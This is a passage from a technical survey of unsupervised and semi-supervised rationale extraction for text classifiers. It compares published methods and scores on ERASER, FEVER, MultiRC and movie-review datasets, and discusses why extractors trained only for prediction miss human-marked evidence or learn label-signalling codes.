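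Even here, a model may select the right sentence without using it. Some phrases in FEVER claims occur mostly with one label, so a model can often guess the label from the claim alone. Glockner and colleagues tested their models on 717 examples from a set other researchers had designed to make such guesses useless. The unsupervised model's task F1 fell from 90.1 to 65.1, and full-text BERT scored 64.5. The model trained with highlights did only slightly better, at 67.8.

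### The information bottleneck extractor

The length penalty of Lei and colleagues always favours selecting less, so nothing but the prediction loss prevents the extractor from selecting nothing. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replace the penalty with a target. Their BERT-based extractor gives each sentence j a probability pⱼ of selection, and the loss is

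E[−log q(y | selected sentences)] + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label y, and π is the share of sentences that the extractor should select on average. The second term measures how far each probability is from that share:

KL(p ‖ π) = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

For MultiRC, π is 0.25, so the term is 0 when p is 0.25, 0.29 when p is 0 (the extractor rules the sentence out), and 1.39 when p is 1 (the extractor is certain to select it). The extractor is now penalized for ruling out every sentence, whereas the old penalty was smallest when it did so.

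The name refers to a method for compressing an input so that the result carries as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Neither quantity is practical to compute for text, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise a bound. They use the prediction loss in place of the information about the label. The information that a selection carries about the text is at most the average divergence between the extractor's distribution over selections and a fixed prior. For masks, this divergence splits into the KL term above and a second part. They treat the second part as constant and drop it, assuming that a sentence's chance of selection is unrelated to how probable its text is.

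The target π, which Paranjape and colleagues keep at or below one half, ensures short rationales. The bound alone doesn't ensure them, since an extractor that always selects everything chooses its mask independently of the text.

They found REINFORCE unstable, so they added random noise to the selection probabilities and passed the result through a smooth function, which lets the gradient reach the extractor. At test time, the extractor selects the highest-scoring fraction π of the sentences in each passage.

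The table compares this objective with others on the same kind of BERT model. All figures are percentages, averaged over five random seeds. The last row comes from a version that replaces the KL term with a loss on human highlights for a quarter of the training examples.

| Training objective | MultiRC: task | MultiRC: token F1 | FEVER: task | FEVER: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, everything selected | 66.8 | 29.1 | 89.5 | 33.7 |
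| No length term | 60.1 | 20.8 | 82.8 | 35.7 |
| Length penalty | 59.7 | 19.9 | 83.1 | 40.9 |
| Length penalty, only above the target | 61.7 | 21.7 | 83.3 | 41.6 |
| Information bottleneck | 62.1 | 24.9 | 84.7 | 42.7 |
| Highlights for 25% of training examples | 66.4 | 54.0 | 88.8 | 63.9 |

On MultiRC, the information bottleneck has the highest token F1 of the unsupervised objectives, but it scores four points lower than selecting all of the text. Selecting a random quarter of the text would score about 21, so the other three objectives are at chance level and the bottleneck is only slightly above it.

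These results also clarify the zeros in ERASER. The plain length penalty uses the same idea as the 2016 model, but it no longer scores 0 with BERT, whole sentences, smoother training and a fixed selection rate. It scores 40.9 on FEVER, about twice the chance level, but only rises to chance on MultiRC. Fixing the training failure was evidently enough for the model to find some of the evidence on FEVER but not on MultiRC.

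The last row shows that the extractor can find much more of the evidence. Training with highlights for a quarter of the examples more than doubled its token F1 on MultiRC and raised the task score by over four points. So without highlights, the extractor lacked the training signal to find this evidence, and better rationales would have improved the predictions too.

Two choices make the unsupervised scores look better than a user without highlights could expect. Paranjape and colleagues tuned their settings, including π, to maximize IOU F1 on validation highlights. They also counted a span as found at an IOU of 0.1 instead of ERASER's 0.5, so their IOU F1 scores (24.3 on MultiRC and 45.5 on FEVER) aren't comparable with those of DeYoung and colleagues.

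A fixed selection rate also suits FEVER poorly. With π at 0.2, the extractor selects two sentences from a ten-sentence text even if people marked only one. This may partly explain why it scores so far below the 73.7 of Glockner and colleagues, whose model also uses BERT and whole sentences. The extractor's task score is also lower (84.7 compared with 90.1), so length can't be the whole explanation.

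Paranjape and colleagues left out e-SNLI because each input has only one or two sentences, the highlights are at the word level, and the examples often require common-sense knowledge. The FEVER errors they show resemble the word matching on MultiRC. The model answered that the text supports the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking", probably because the text mentions forced labour.

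### Later work

Ghoshal, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *QUASER*, with Paranjape among them, went on to develop a more scalable extractor for question answering.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) retested the information bottleneck extractor with three random seeds in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*. Without highlights, its sentence-level F1 was 23.1 on MultiRC and 38.9 on FEVER, close to the original token-level scores of 24.9 and 42.7. With a quarter of the highlights, it scored 52.7 on MultiRC, about the same as before. On FEVER it scored only 38.4, compared with 63.9 in the original paper, and did no better than the unsupervised version. The low unsupervised scores therefore look reliable, but the benefit of highlights on FEVER is less certain.

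Yeo and colleagues propose using a second model already trained to judge entailment. They fine-tune it on 10% of the human highlights, treating evidence for a true claim as entailment, evidence against a false one as contradiction, and all other sentences as neutral. They then use this model to label the sentences in the training data and train the extractor on those labels. The extractor reached a sentence F1 of 56.4 on MultiRC and 80.1 on FEVER, compared with 64.1 and 83.4 for an extractor trained on all the highlights.

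Yeo and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 100% over unsupervised approaches, but the only unsupervised approach in their comparison is the information bottleneck. On FEVER, the one-sentence model of Glockner and colleagues had already reached a sentence F1 of 79.7 in 2020 without highlights, although they scored each selection against the closest single rationale, which is more lenient. On MultiRC, the same model's sentence F1 was only 21.4, so the 56.4 is a large improvement there, but it required human highlights.

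## Results on movie reviews

A film review usually states its verdict many times. In ERASER's 200 test reviews, people marked an average of 145 tokens out of 775, in nine separate passages. Yu and colleagues, who report these figures in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call the highlights "over-complete" because many of the marked phrases would predict the label by themselves. An extractor needs only a few of these phrases to predict well, and its training objective doesn't reward it for selecting the rest.

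### ERASER's scores

DeYoung and colleagues tested their version of the 2016 model on these reviews, with and without highlights in training. They also tested two pipelines that select whole sentences and always train on highlights.

| Model | Highlights in training | Task F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model with BERT | No | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.012 |
| 2016 model with BERT | Yes | 0.914 | 0.285 | 0.124 |
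| Pipeline with recurrent networks | Yes | 0.750 | 0.139 | 0.063 |
| Pipeline with BERT | Yes | 0.860 | 0.145 | 0.075 |

The movie reviews are the only ERASER dataset on which training with highlights lowered the 2016 model's token F1. The same training raised its IOU F1 about tenfold, so which version agrees more closely with the human highlights depends on the score used.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and people marked two separate phrases of ten tokens each.

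| Selection | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens | 0.33 | 0 |
| Every second token of both phrases | 0.67 | 0 |
| Six adjacent tokens from one phrase, and 14 adjacent unmarked tokens | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The huge selection and the scattered one both get credit on token F1 but score zero on IOU F1, because no selected span is about the same size as a marked phrase. The last selection has the lowest token F1, but one of its two spans matches one of the two marked phrases. The unsupervised model in ERASER could have produced its scores by selecting far too much text, scattered words, or some mixture of the two.

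Its token F1 of 0.322 is almost exactly what selecting every word would score (about 0.32, if people marked 19% of the text). But the same score is possible at any selection rate above about 4%, so F1 alone doesn't show how much better than chance the selections are. A model that selected 10% of the text with 47% precision would also score 0.322, and its selections would be two and a half times as accurate as random ones. A model that selected half the text with 22% precision would get the same score while barely beating chance.

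DeYoung and colleagues don't report how much text the model selected, and the penalty weights aren't enough to work it out. If the length penalty counts tokens, as in 2016, selecting a whole review adds about 7.7 to the loss, more than ten times the loss from guessing the label at random (0.69). If the code averages the penalty over the length of the review, selecting everything adds only 0.01. The IOU F1 of 0.012 shows that the model didn't select everything in every review, since that would score 0, but it is too low to show much else. The token F1 therefore doesn't show whether the model found the text people marked.

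The scores for a classifier that reads the full review are easier to interpret. The classifier had a task F1 of 0.970, and DeYoung and colleagues ranked its input tokens with the same methods they used on MultiRC and e-SNLI.

| Token scores | AUPRC | Drop in confidence after deleting the top-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
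| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders in the two columns. LIME was best at finding the tokens the classifier depended on, but its agreement with people was barely above random. A classifier can evidently get 97% of reviews right while relying heavily on words that people didn't mark.

The random score is higher than the marked share of about 19%, though one would expect the two to be about equal for long texts. Shorter reviews may have a larger marked share, which would raise an average that counts every review equally. If so, the token F1 for selecting everything may also be somewhat above 0.32.

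### Praise in bad reviews

The sentence-selecting model of Glockner and colleagues, which did well on FEVER, did poorly on movie reviews. Trained without highlights, it had a task F1 of 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points over three runs. BERT scored 90.1% using the full text, and always giving the same answer would score 33.3%.

Glockner and colleagues partly blame the small training set and the long reviews, but their main explanation is that a review often contains evidence for both labels. Their model takes its answer from the single sentence with the highest score. If a negative review praises the lead actor, that sentence points to "positive". Training should lower its score, but a similar sentence in a positive review should get a high score. Because the model reads each sentence separately, it can't tell the two cases apart.

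One sentence is usually enough to classify a review, though. When trained with highlights, the same model also used a single sentence and had a task F1 of 85.6%. People had highlighted text in 86.9% of the sentences it selected, compared with 50.1% for the unsupervised version, which had no way to learn which sentences state the reviewer's verdict.

Paranjape and colleagues found similar errors in their information bottleneck extractor. In one negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City*, the writer praises the original *Babe* and mentions the sequel's rave reviews before explaining what went wrong. The model classified the review as positive, based on sentences about the first film and the critics' praise for the sequel.

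Their full results on movie reviews are below, in percent. As on MultiRC, the IOU threshold is 0.1 instead of ERASER's 0.5.

| Training objective | Task | Token F1 | IOU F1 (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, everything selected | 91.0 | 35.1 | 47.3 |
| No length term | 78.2 | 24.6 | 37.9 |
| Length penalty | 78.6 | 23.5 | 34.7 |
| Length penalty, only above the target | 81.8 | 22.8 | 34.4 |
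| Information bottleneck | 84.0 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| Highlights for 25% of training examples | 85.4 | 28.2 | 43.4 |

Selecting all of the text beats every extractor on both overlap scores. The bottleneck extractor selects about 40% of the sentences and has a token F1 of 27.5%, which is no better than chance, because a random 40% of the text would score 26% to 28%.

Training on human highlights added less than a point of token F1 on movie reviews, compared with 29 points on MultiRC. One likely reason is that the extractor selects whole sentences, while people marked phrases. Another is that the training highlights come from an annotator who didn't have to mark all the evidence, while the test highlights are comprehensive.

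When Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a model on the human highlights alone, it scored 97.0% on the task, six points above the full-text model. This suggests the extractor would have predicted better if it had found the highlighted text, though truncation could account for much of the gap. Their models take at most 512 tokens, so the full-text model's input leaves out the last third of an average review, where many reviewers sum up. The ERASER classifier, which has an extra network to get past this limit, also scored 97.0% from the full text.

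Selecting words instead of sentences worked better. With the word-level architecture from ERASER, the bottleneck objective reached a task score of 93.5% and an IOU F1 of 52.1%, while the length penalty with a target reached 92.0% and 48.9%. Paranjape and colleagues don't report token F1 for these models.

### Selecting words with A2R

Yu and colleagues also switched from sentences to single tokens for movie reviews. They penalised any model that selected more than 20% of a review or more than ten separate spans, and took both limits from statistics on the human highlights. The table gives percentages.

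| Model | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 35.6 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| HardKuma | 31.1 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| A2R | 48.7 | 31.9 | 34.9 |

Randomly chosen words would have a precision of about 19%, so all three models find a good deal of the marked text. A2R seems to have selected roughly 95 tokens per review, or 12%, based on its precision and recall. A random selection of that size would have a token F1 of about 15%. A2R's 34.9% is more than twice that, but only about three points above the score for selecting the whole review. In the beer reviews, A2R beat that baseline by more than 35 points on every aspect.

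Yu and colleagues also list a score of 13.9% for an earlier implementation of RNP. That is the same as the token F1 of ERASER's recurrent pipeline, a different model trained on highlights, so it probably isn't a fair baseline for RNP.

### Adding noise to the rationale

A trainable BERT extractor did badly on beer reviews. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) proposes a way to make one work. The researchers worry that a powerful extractor can learn to exploit the predictor's quirks.

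Their remedy is to damage the selection during training. Before the predictor receives the selected words, the procedure replaces some of them with random words from the vocabulary. Unimportant words are the likeliest to go. The measure of importance is TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in one review and rare in the others. If wᵢ is the TF-IDF of word i, w_max the highest value in the review, and n the number of words in the review, the probability of replacing word i is

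pᵢ = p · n · (w_max − wᵢ) / Σⱼ (w_max − wⱼ)

The constant p sets the average probability of replacement. For example, if a four-word text has TF-IDF values of 0, 1, 1 and 4 and p is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.32, 0.24, 0.24 and 0, so the most distinctive word is never replaced. The random replacements are also mostly unimportant words, to avoid inserting a word like "masterpiece" into a bad review. There is no noise at test time.

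If the extractor starts to select "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, the noise often destroys this signal, so the predictor can't rely on it and the extractor gains little by sending it. Distinctive opinion words usually reach the predictor intact. But TF-IDF doesn't measure whether a word is evidence, so the name of an admired director could survive just as well. The method can also make the extractor miss common words that are part of the evidence. For example, people had marked the clause "the film is cast perfectly", but the model trained with noise left out "film".

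Storek and colleagues added the noise to a version of A2R that uses BERT in both the extractor and the predictor. This version selects the 20% of tokens with the highest attention scores. On ERASER's movie reviews, the noise raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.7% and token F1 from 36.4% to 38.6%, averaged over five random seeds. The 2.2-point gain in F1 is smaller than the standard deviation without noise (2.8 points), and Storek and colleagues report it as significant only at the 10% level.

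The next table compares the unsupervised extractors. The selection rates for RNP, HardKuma and A2R are estimates from their precision and recall, and the random scores assume that people marked 18.7% of the text. Selecting all of the text would score about 32%.

| Extractor | Text selected | Token F1 | Random selection of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model with BERT | Not reported | 32.2 | – |
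| Information bottleneck | 40% of sentences | 27.5 | 26 |
| RNP | 11% | 24.1 | 14 |
| HardKuma | 17% | 27.0 | 18 |
| A2R | 12% | 34.9 | 15 |
| A2R with BERT | 20% | 36.4 | 19 |
| A2R with BERT and noise | 20% | 38.6 | 19 |

The lead over the original A2R may not be real. The 38.6% is the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall (38.5% and 38.7%). By the same formula, the original A2R would score 38.5% instead of the printed 34.9%, about equal to the best model in the table. Switching to BERT would then have lowered agreement by about two points, and adding noise would only have recovered that loss. This would fit the beer results, where BERT also made selections worse.

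### A larger benchmark

Noise made a bigger difference on a new benchmark, which Storek and colleagues built because BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn. They call it the USR Movie Review dataset, after "unsupervised selective rationalization". It has 40,000 IMDb reviews without highlights for training and another 10,000 for validation. The test set is all 2,000 of the highlighted reviews in ERASER, which come from an older newsgroup archive. Storek and colleagues searched for sentences shared between the two sources and found none. As with the beer reviews, training data is plentiful and the highlights are used only for testing. The IMDb reviews tend to be shorter, so the benchmark also tests whether a model works despite a change in style.

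They tried the extractor with its BERT weights frozen and with trainable ones. The figures are percentages, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Extractor | Accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 85.0 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| Frozen BERT, noise | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 30.5 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 0.8 |
| Trainable BERT | 82.4 ± 8.6 | 27.6 ± 3.0 | 29.1 ± 5.3 |
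| Trainable BERT, noise | 87.9 ± 1.8 | 33.3 ± 0.8 | 38.4 ± 1.9 |

Without noise, the trainable extractor agreed with people less than the frozen one did, but with noise it agreed more and was more accurate. This is consistent with the extractor using its extra capacity to exploit the predictor. The large spread in accuracy without noise suggests that at least one run failed, so some of the average gain may come from avoiding failed runs. Storek and colleagues warn that noise can also make training less predictable, although it didn't here.

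The noise-trained model's token F1 of 33.3% on the 2,000 reviews is a better result than its 38.6% on ERASER's test reviews. Most of the 2,000 reviews have only the original highlights, which are not comprehensive. The model selects 20% of the text, and its precision of 24.4% and recall of 52.7% imply that people marked about 9%. Selecting everything would then score about 17%, and selecting at random at the same rate about 13%. The model scores roughly twice the select-everything baseline on these reviews, but only about a fifth more than that baseline on ERASER's test set.

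The highlights themselves limit how high any such score can be. Storek and colleagues describe them as inconsistent, with a few short phrases marked in one review and several whole sentences in another. An extractor that always selects 20% of the text can't match both.

The method had mixed results on other tasks. On MultiRC, noise raised sentence-level F1 from 19.3% to 23.8% with almost no change in accuracy. On FEVER, it raised F1 from 36.7% to 39.5%, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%.

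### Are low-overlap rationales unhelpful to readers?

Researchers can also show people the rationale and study their responses instead of measuring overlap. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, with a small user study of their method, FRESH.

FRESH trains the extractor and predictor separately. A classifier first learns the task from full texts, and a method such as attention or gradients scores each word by its importance to that classifier. The highest-scoring words become the rationale, either directly or through an extractor trained to predict them. A separate predictor then learns the task from the rationales alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale only needs to show which text the final predictor used. Because the extractor never trains against that predictor, the two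 have little opportunity to learn a code in which the choice of words signals the label.

In the user study, people rated how readable the rationales were and tried to classify each text from its rationale alone, as the predictor does. Jain and colleagues report that variants of FRESH gave better predictive performance than models trained end to end, in both the automatic and the manual evaluations. This kind of test measures whether a rationale is enough for a reader to classify the text, without using human highlights.

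On movie reviews, an extractor that selects little text can get a low overlap score even when people highlighted what it selected, because the highlights are so long. ERASER's BERT pipeline bases its prediction on one sentence per review, and its token F1 was 0.145. The average sentence has about 21 tokens, so even a sentence that people had highlighted in full would score only about 0.25. Glockner and colleagues scored the same pipeline by sentence, against the closest single highlight, and found that 87.9% of the sentences it selected contained evidence people had marked.

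A rationale may have a low token F1 on this dataset simply because it is short, so a low score doesn't imply that readers would find it unhelpful. The bottleneck extractor has a higher token F1 than the BERT pipeline (27.5% against 14.5%), but its selections are no closer to the highlights than random text of the same length.

The verdict appears in so many places in a film review that people might guess the label from almost any few sentences. Readers' accuracy at classifying reviews from extracted rationales therefore means little without a comparison with random excerpts of the same length. A reader could also get the label right from a dozen scattered adjectives and still find them a poor explanation. Unlike token F1, IOU F1 gives some indication of this problem.

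DeYoung and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Strout, Zhang and Mooney in which people preferred the rationales of a model trained with human highlights to those of a model trained without them. Closer agreement with human highlights may therefore make rationales more appealing to readers, even where a low agreement score is weak evidence of whether they are useful.

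## Why training for prediction does not single out the human evidence

Low overlap with human highlights can mean that training went wrong, but an extractor that reaches the lowest possible training loss can also have low overlap. This is easier to see when the objective is in terms of information, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues write it in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*:

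maximise I(Y; M ∘ X) over short masks M with few gaps

Here X is the text, Y is the label, and M ∘ X is the text that the mask leaves visible. The mutual information I is the amount by which a selection Z reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a label with two equally common values has 1 bit of it. If a selection points to the right value with probability a, whichever value that is, it carries

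1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits. This is 0 when a is 0.5 and 1 when a is 1.

Most of the classifiers in these experiments train on cross-entropy, which is low when the predictor gives the correct label a high probability. For a given way of selecting text, the lowest possible average cross-entropy is H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains given the selected text Z. The predictor reaches this minimum only if it outputs the true probabilities. The selected text carries H(Y) − H(Y | Z) of information about the label, and H(Y) depends only on the data. So if the extractor and predictor are powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss, their selection also carries the most information. The extractor is sure to select the human evidence only if no other selection of the permitted length carries as much.

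### Evidence that repeats itself

Suppose people highlight three sentences of equal length, and each one is enough to determine the label. Any one of them then provides the full 1 bit of information about the label. Adding a second would lengthen the selection without adding information, so the best selection is a single sentence. Measured against the human highlights, that selection has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and a token F1 of 0.5.

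This argument holds only if the evidence is fully redundant. If each sentence matches the label only 90% of the time and their errors are independent, one sentence carries 0.53 bits about the label, two carry 0.74 and three carry 0.86. The extra sentences then add information, and the length penalty determines how many the extractor selects. With full redundancy, a looser limit doesn't help. A fixed selection rate would force the extractor to select more text, but the objective would score a second marked sentence the same as any filler.

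Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, propose a remedy that also takes the unselected text into account. If R is the selection and Rᶜ is the rest of the text, they require

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

for some positive margin h. In other words, the label must be harder to predict from the unselected text than from the selection. An extractor that selects one of the three sentences fails this test, because the other two still settle the label. Only selecting all three passes.

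To enforce this, they train a complement predictor on the unselected text. If L is the loss of the ordinary predictor and Lᶜ that of the complement predictor, the extractor incurs an additional penalty of

max(0, L − Lᶜ + h)

If the loss is 0.3 on the selection and 0.4 on the complement, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.4. The extractor can reduce the penalty by moving useful words into the selection, which removes them from the complement predictor's input. Carton, Mei and Resnick independently proposed a similar design in 2018 for finding personal attacks in social media posts.

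Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that a selection minimises the combined loss if it contains enough information, leaves little useful text behind and has an acceptable length. The proof assumes that such a selection exists, which is false if the length limit allows only one of the three sentences. Complement control therefore works fully only when the limit leaves room for all the evidence.

Their own results suggest that this matters. They cut beer reviews down to the comments on appearance, limited selections to about eight words, and trained a separate classifier on the words left over. This classifier was 74.6% accurate with the 2016 extractor and 73.2% accurate when the extractor also had complement control. A classifier that read everything was 87.1% accurate. Most of the repeated evidence evidently stayed outside the selection in both cases. On full reviews, where extractors could select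 20% of the text, complement control raised recall by about five points.

### A cue that predicts better than the evidence

Suppose that the marked evidence matches a balanced label 90% of the time, and an unmarked cue of the same length matches it 92% of the time. The evidence carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and the cue carries 0.60. If the extractor has room for only one of them, the cue scores higher on the training objective, so the extractor selects it and the overlap with the evidence is zero. If it has room for both and their errors are independent, together they carry 0.77 bits. The extractor then selects both, for a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.67. A strict length limit therefore reduces agreement with the marked evidence here.

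The cue can win only if it has information about the label that the marked text lacks. Correlation between aspects of a beer isn't enough, as a causal graph by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, helps to show. In their graph, the comments on smell cause the smell label, while a hidden factor such as the brand's reputation affects the comments on both smell and taste:

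taste comments ← reputation → smell comments → smell label

In their numerical example, every variable is either good or bad, and each arrow passes on the value correctly 90% of the time. The taste comments then agree with the smell comments with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and with the smell label with probability 0.82 · 0.9 + 0.18 · 0.1 = 0.756.

The taste comments therefore predict the smell label far better than chance without causing it. But their 75.6% accuracy corresponds to only 0.20 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.53 for the smell comments. All their information about the label comes through the smell comments, so in this graph they can never be more informative than the smell comments. Liu and colleagues argue that such correlations create many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. These can keep training from finding the best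 selection, which is still the smell comments.

Liu and colleagues assume that annotators assign the smell label after reading the smell comments, but BeerAdvocate reviewers rate the smell themselves. Their comments and ratings both reflect what they thought of it. A brief or lukewarm comment conveys that opinion imperfectly, so enthusiasm elsewhere in the review can add information about the rating. The 92% cue could therefore occur in this dataset.

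An extractor trained only for prediction also has no basis for choosing between passages that are about equally informative. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a beer review whose comments on palate predict the smell label about as well as its comments on aroma do.

### Causal criteria

Liu and colleagues propose a criterion based on d-separation, a rule for reading independence off a causal graph. Two variables are independent given what is known if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the middle variable of a chain (→ o →) or a fork (← o →) blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (→ o ←), the path is blocked unless the variable there or one of its effects is known. In the beer graph, the taste comments are independent of the smell label once the smell comments are known.

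Liu and colleagues select text so that the label depends as little as possible on the unselected text, given the selection. Selecting the smell comments removes this dependence completely, but selecting the taste comments leaves some of it, because the unselected smell comments still affect the label. They prove that the dependence disappears exactly when the selection contains all the direct causes of the label in the text, provided the label doesn't affect the text.

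The proof also assumes that the text contains every direct cause of the label. If the reviewer's opinion causes both the comments and the rating, the smell comments no longer block the path from taste to the rating, so the criterion would also favour including the taste comments.

In practice, Liu and colleagues measure the dependence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of label probabilities, one based on the full text and the other on the selection. With exact probabilities, its average is

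E[KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z))] = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X)

The last term doesn't depend on the selection. Minimising this divergence therefore gives the same best selection as maximising mutual information, although Liu and colleagues present it as an alternative. In the example with independent errors, selecting the cue leaves 0.17 bits unexplained and selecting the evidence leaves 0.24, so their criterion also selects the cue.

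The training procedure differs in that the predictor learns from full texts as well as selections, and the extractor learns to reproduce the predictor's full-text output instead of the label. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 13.7 points of F1 on correlated beer reviews, and an F1 of 87.1% with BERT on appearance, where FR scored 29.8%. Because the best possible selection is the same, these gains probably come from avoiding bad solutions during training. Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the settings.

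Zhang and colleagues use a different causal criterion in CR, one of the methods in the BERT comparison on beer reviews. For each selected word, they estimate the probability that keeping the word gives the observed label and removing it gives another, with the rest of the selection unchanged. A selection's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, and training favours selections with a high lower bound on this score. In a simulation, the label depended on two variables, and a third was a noisy copy of one of them. Including the copy did not change accuracy on similar data but lowered the causal score.

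This criterion can distinguish evidence from a correlated cue when training for prediction can't, but it needs strong assumptions. One is that removing a selected word never corrects a wrong label, yet removing praise for the lead actor from a negative film review might do so. The criterion also penalises repetition. If three sentences are each enough to determine the label and the extractor selects all of them, removing any one changes nothing, so each scores zero. That suits Zhang and colleagues' aim of avoiding redundant text, but it moves the selection away from human highlights that mark all the evidence.

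In 2020, Chang and colleagues introduced another approach, which selects text whose relation to the label stays the same across several subsets of the data. Liu and colleagues object that dividing the data usefully requires knowing the spurious cues in advance.

### Selections that work as a code

An extractor can also signal the label through its choice of tokens, for example by selecting a comma from every positive text and a full stop from every negative one. If the extractor infers the label correctly 95% of the time, that single token carries 0.71 bits of information about the label, more than evidence that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

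Yu, Chang and colleagues call this failure degeneration. In one of their examples, the extractor selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. Such a code is short and predicts the label well, so the basic objective does not rule it out. Length limits even favour codes, because they need little text.

A code requires an extractor that can classify the text and a predictor that learns the same convention. Liu and colleagues described in 2022 how one could develop by accident. Early in training, the extractor might select a hyphen in negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate the hyphen with a negative label, which further rewards the extractor for selecting it in negative reviews.

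When Yu, Chang and colleagues trained the 2016 model on comments about a beer's appearance, it tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a review that also praised a "huge tan head". They suspect that the extractor was using a code in which some colours signalled a positive label and others a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read all the text, which they take as a sign that the code didn't carry over to new reviews. However, reviewers may rate some colours higher than others, in which case colour is a spurious cue or even real evidence.

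*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls such selections Trojan explanations, because they carry information in a form that a reader wouldn't expect. The signal might be the position of the selected words, an arbitrary feature such as the number of commas, or missing evidence. If an extractor selects evidence for every label but one, the lack of evidence identifies the remaining label, much as models on MultiRC could answer "false" when they found no support.

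To test whether the positions of the selected words signal a model's decision, separate networks were trained to predict each model's decision from its mask alone, without any words. For the 2016 design, these networks were right 69.1% of the time on IMDb film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 41.4% on AG News, which sorts news stories into four classes, so guessing would give 25%. For FRESH, which trains the extractor and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%.

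Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the predictors use this information. The position of genuine evidence can also depend on the label, as it does in e-SNLI's neutral pairs, so being able to predict the label from the mask doesn't prove that the mask encodes it deliberately. The results do show that the mask contains enough information for such a code.

Complement control can detect a code that leaves the evidence in the unselected text. Yu, Chang and colleagues tested it on an extractor that also receives a label prediction based on the full text, which makes a code especially easy to produce. The table gives percent accuracy on the comments about appearance.

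| Extractor | From the selected words | From the unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| With predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| With predicted label and complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without complement control, the selected words predicted the label almost as well as the full text did, yet the unselected words were more informative than those left over by random selection, as would happen if the selection were a code for the label. Complement control made the unselected words much less informative and slightly reduced accuracy.

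Adding a complement predictor, which sees only the unselected text, still can't guarantee that the main predictor uses the evidence. An extractor could select all the opinion words, which would hide them from the complement predictor, and also select a comma as a code for the answer. Overlap with human highlights would be high even if the main predictor used only the comma.

In FR, the extractor and predictor share the network that reads the text, which is meant to stop the predictor from learning the code. Liu and colleagues define a token as uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label probabilities unchanged. They argue that at the optimum, the shared network gives every selection made only of such tokens the same internal representation, so the predictor couldn't tell a comma from a full stop.

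The proof's inference from an unchanged selection to an unchanged internal representation is weak, because a linear layer can give two different representations the same score. The argument makes it plausible that there will be fewer codes, but it doesn't prove that they can't occur.

### Early selections that become permanent

Even when the human evidence is the most informative selection, the extractor may not learn to select it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues explain this using an example with two sentences, A and B, where A predicts the label better. The table gives the losses.

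| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects A | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects B | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the extractor first selects B, so the predictor learns from B and the loss is 2. If only the extractor switches to A, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor hasn't learned to use A. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Both therefore stay with B, although switching together would reduce the loss to 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking.

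They also prove a general result about the shape of the loss. If the extractor selects A with probability π, the average loss is 20 − 19π with a predictor fitted to A and 2 + 8π with a predictor fitted to B. The lower of the two is 2 when π is 0, rises to 7.3 when π is 2/3, and falls to 1 when π is 1. If the extractor starts at π = 0.5 and the predictor adapts to it, small changes that reduce the loss lead towards B, even though always selecting A would give a lower loss.

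For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in π, so the lowest loss across predictors is a concave curve, which can have a separate minimum at each end. If one predictor could make full use of both sentences, though, the loss would be the straight line π + 2(1 − π), which falls steadily as the extractor shifts to A, and the extractor would not get stuck on B. With ordinary evidence, interlocking therefore requires a predictor that has too little capacity to learn both sentences or has been trained too little on one of them.

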